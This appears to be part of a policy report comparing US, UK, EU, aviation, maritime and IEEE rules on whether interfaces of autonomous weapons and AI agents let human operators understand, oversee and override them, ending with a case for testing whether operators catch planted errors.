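### American weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) binds the US armed forces and the Pentagon's other agencies. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. For both kinds, the interface must:

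- be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by making clear which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform
- give transparent feedback on the system's status
- provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The first rule applies well to the F/A-18 shootdown, because a screen stating that a ready launcher would fire by itself might have shown the tactical director what his order was about to do. The rules would have helped less in the Tornado shootdown, because the missile symbol on the operators' screen was easy to understand. The three rules cover plans and status (level 1 of the SAT model), but they do not require the screen to show why the system classified a track as a missile or how likely the classification is to be wrong.

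A separate rule requires that "relevant personnel" be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources, to a degree that suits the harm an unintended engagement could do. Those personnel could be engineers or investigators, so a developer could probably comply by giving them good analysis tools without showing the crew any reasons.

The directive relies on training for much of the rest. It requires the armed services to make sure that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. Patriot crews lacked this understanding because the warnings from operational tests never reached their training.

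Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify that developers have shown that the interface, training and doctrine allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

However, the directive exempts some weapons from this review. One exemption covers systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they engage only equipment and an operator supervises them. A new air-defence battery like Patriot would probably qualify for this exemption. Its interface would still have to follow the three rules, but the three officials would not have to check it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

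The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to the brigade's blood-carrying drones. Whether it covers targeting software is less clear. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande note that people still read the definition of an autonomous weapon as referring to the drone or missile, but want it to include software that selects targets and directs weapons.

### Changes to the US rules in 2026

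The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the 2023 directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Military Times was still citing the 2023 version nearly two weeks after the deadline, so the update had probably not been published by then.

It is also hard to know how strictly the Pentagon applies the current version. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review or how it went. Outsiders therefore can't tell what kind of demonstration would satisfy the officials.

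Congress may add more specific rules. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill intended to clarify it. The bill would require weapons to give their operators adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The logic would be difficult to record for a neural network.

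The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which may be its most useful provision for judging interfaces. A near miss in which an operator stopped a wrong engagement is evidence that supervision worked, and enough such cases would show which displays had helped. But it is uncertain whether the bill will pass, and the House version is less specific. The Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work as intended, also faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

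Existing guidelines don't always shape what developers build. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements didn't align with those principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage.

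### British defence policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is broader than the US directive. It covers the ministry's use of AI in general, so it would apply to a British version of the blood-carrying drones. As internal policy, it binds the ministry's staff but applies to suppliers mainly through their contracts.

JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry announced in 2022. The principle most relevant to interfaces, "understanding", requires that the people concerned appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that designers explicitly build in ways to make this possible. Unlike the US interface rules, this principle applies to individual outputs as well as to the system's status. But "appropriately" doesn't specify how much people must understand. A crew could understand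 that a symbol means "anti-radiation missile" without understanding how weak the evidence for that classification is.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and some on deployers, the organisations that use them. Its interface rules apply to "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that these include systems used in certain areas of education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An AI agent that edits code or buys museum tickets would not normally count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would.

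Under Article 12, such an agent must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how it works. The log might record when the agent scored an application but not why the score was low.

Article 13 requires the agent's operation to be transparent enough for the company to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the agent's accuracy, known risks and human oversight arrangements. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the agent's output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly oblige the provider to build an explanation for each ranking.

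Article 14 comes closest to regulating the screen itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the recruiter who supervises the agent must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
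- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency towards over-reliance
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse a ranking, or decide not to use the agent at all
- intervene, or stop the agent safely.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and the drafters were right to take over-reliance seriously. But being aware of a bias doesn't prevent it. Tatasciore's participants knew the Recommender could be wrong and still accepted more than a quarter of its wrong recommendations. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, but that would probably change little.

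*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. The division matters because each controls only part of the problem. The provider designs the recruiter's screen, but the company that deploys the system decides whether she has two minutes or twenty seconds to review each application.

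A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. The second check adds less if both people start from the same computer-generated label. National or EU lawmakers can lift this rule for police, migration and border work if they consider it disproportionate.

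These articles do not cover most of the vehicles and weapons discussed so far. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For aircraft, marine equipment and road vehicles that already have their own EU safety laws, the Act mainly requires future rules under those laws to take its standards into account.

The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

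### Objectives for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has produced the most detailed description of what an explanation should be like. Its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, is for companies seeking approval for systems that assist people or work alongside them. It does not cover more advanced automation.

EASA calls the explanations that pilots and controllers see during their work "operational explainability". Its objectives cover four main properties:

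- Content: the explanation should help the user judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate.
- Clarity: its form should be clear and unambiguous.
- Level of detail: this should suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how much people generally trust the system.
- Timing: the explanation should come when the user needs it, given how urgent the situation is.

Users should also be able to ask for more detail, and the developer should make sure that the explanation is valid.

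Controllers working with Hawk, the rule-based air traffic agent, could see its headings for AKK8 clearly and in good time, but not why the aircraft needed them. A display like this might satisfy the US directive's rules on status and comprehensibility, but it would not meet EASA's objective on content.

The concept paper is guidance, not law. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to meet the AI Act's requirements. That proposal started a rulemaking process and was not itself binding.

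### A voluntary code for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships and scheduled its adoption for May 2026. The code is voluntary at this stage, and the IMO planned to gain experience with it before a binding version takes effect in 2032. For now, a ship without a crew needs permission from the country whose flag it flies to operate in international waters.

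The code sets goals for designers instead of prescribing a screen layout. Zhang and colleagues report that the draft treats human factors as a core concern, with provisions on the operational context, risk assessment, system design and connectivity. It applies to remote control stations as well as ships, because the person responsible may be on shore or on another vessel. A designer would need to show, for example, that an operator could still handle the ship safely when a weak connection delays the video from its cameras.

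Zhang and colleagues suggest a more specific display that shows which of the international collision rules the autopilot is applying. If the screen stated that the ship was holding course because the other vessel had to give way, a navigator could check this legally relevant reason against the radar and the rulebook, and contest it if necessary. The display would also expose a common source of trouble, in which both ships are following the rules but applying different ones.

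### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. It has no separate scale for commanders or managers. A buyer can specify the levels it wants, and an assessor can check whether the product meets them.

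The warehouse planner that Krarup and colleagues tested shows how the levels for users work.

| Level | What the user gets | The warehouse planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A guide to how the system works, with examples of its behaviour | The developer would have to write one |
| 2 | Interactive training in simulated situations | The developer would have to build it |
| 3 | On request, a brief reason for what the system just did | Partly: it compares the plan with the operator's alternative |
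| 4 | On request, what the system would do in a given situation | Yes, if the planner can express the situation as a constraint |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | No |

With a guide and some training exercises, the developer could reasonably claim level 4. The standard can therefore help a warehouse manager compare two products, because "level 4 for users" is much easier to check than "transparent".

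The levels measure what kinds of explanation are available, not how much they help. A planner with a wrong travel time in its model would still be at level 4. A higher level isn't necessarily better for the operator. Level 5, like the adaptive ship display that Zhang and colleagues proposed, risks hiding reasons when the operator needs them.

### Does any text require proof that operators catch errors?

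None of these texts requires evidence that operators reject more wrong decisions when they can see the interface's explanations, though some come closer to requiring it than others.

| Text | Force | Nearest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon | Developers demonstrate that the interface and training allow human judgement |
| JSP 936 | Binds the Ministry of Defence | The people concerned understand the outputs |
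| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | People can spot anomalies, stay aware of over-reliance and override the system |
| EASA's objectives | Guidance | Explanations help users judge whether a decision is appropriate |
| IMO code | Voluntary | Designers take human factors into account |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Explanations of a given kind are available |

The US directive comes nearest because it requires a demonstration. But an interface can allow people to exercise judgement without improving that judgement. Officials could approve a weapon after watching a trained crew stop it on command, even though this wouldn't show whether the crew would know when to stop it.

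Article 14 could be read as requiring more than its wording strictly does, because someone has to decide what "effectively overseen" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. For the hiring agent, an assessor using a checklist would check whether the recruiter can reverse a ranking. In an experiment, the assessor would give recruiters a set of rankings, some of them known to be wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they reversed.

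There are good reasons for regulators to hesitate. If a system makes one mistake in 200 decisions, testers would have to watch about 20,000 decisions to see 100 mistakes. They would need to plant errors in a simulator instead, where frequent errors may keep people unusually alert. Small tests also prove little. If operators reject 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95 per cent interval for their true rate is roughly

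0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100)

or 61 to 79 per cent, assuming that each decision is independent. With only 20 planted errors, it would be about 50 to 90 per cent. And a single pass mark would make little sense for both a missile crew and a recruiter.

These are reasons to test interfaces carefully rather than accept a list of features. The new interface in the third Magentic-UI study would have passed a rule that only requires information to be available, even though it didn't help people catch more errors. Regulators could let each field set its own pass mark and require developers to report how often operators rejected wrong decisions and how often they accepted right ones.

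Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, speaking at the September hearing on military AI, called for tests under realistic time pressure that also examine whether operators can interrupt the system. The Pentagon could plant errors in such tests without creating a new procedure, because its officials must already see a demonstration before they approve a weapon for fielding. It would also have to extend that review to the defensive systems it now exempts. Otherwise, a new Patriot could still reach its crew before anyone had tested whether they would question a false missile symbol.
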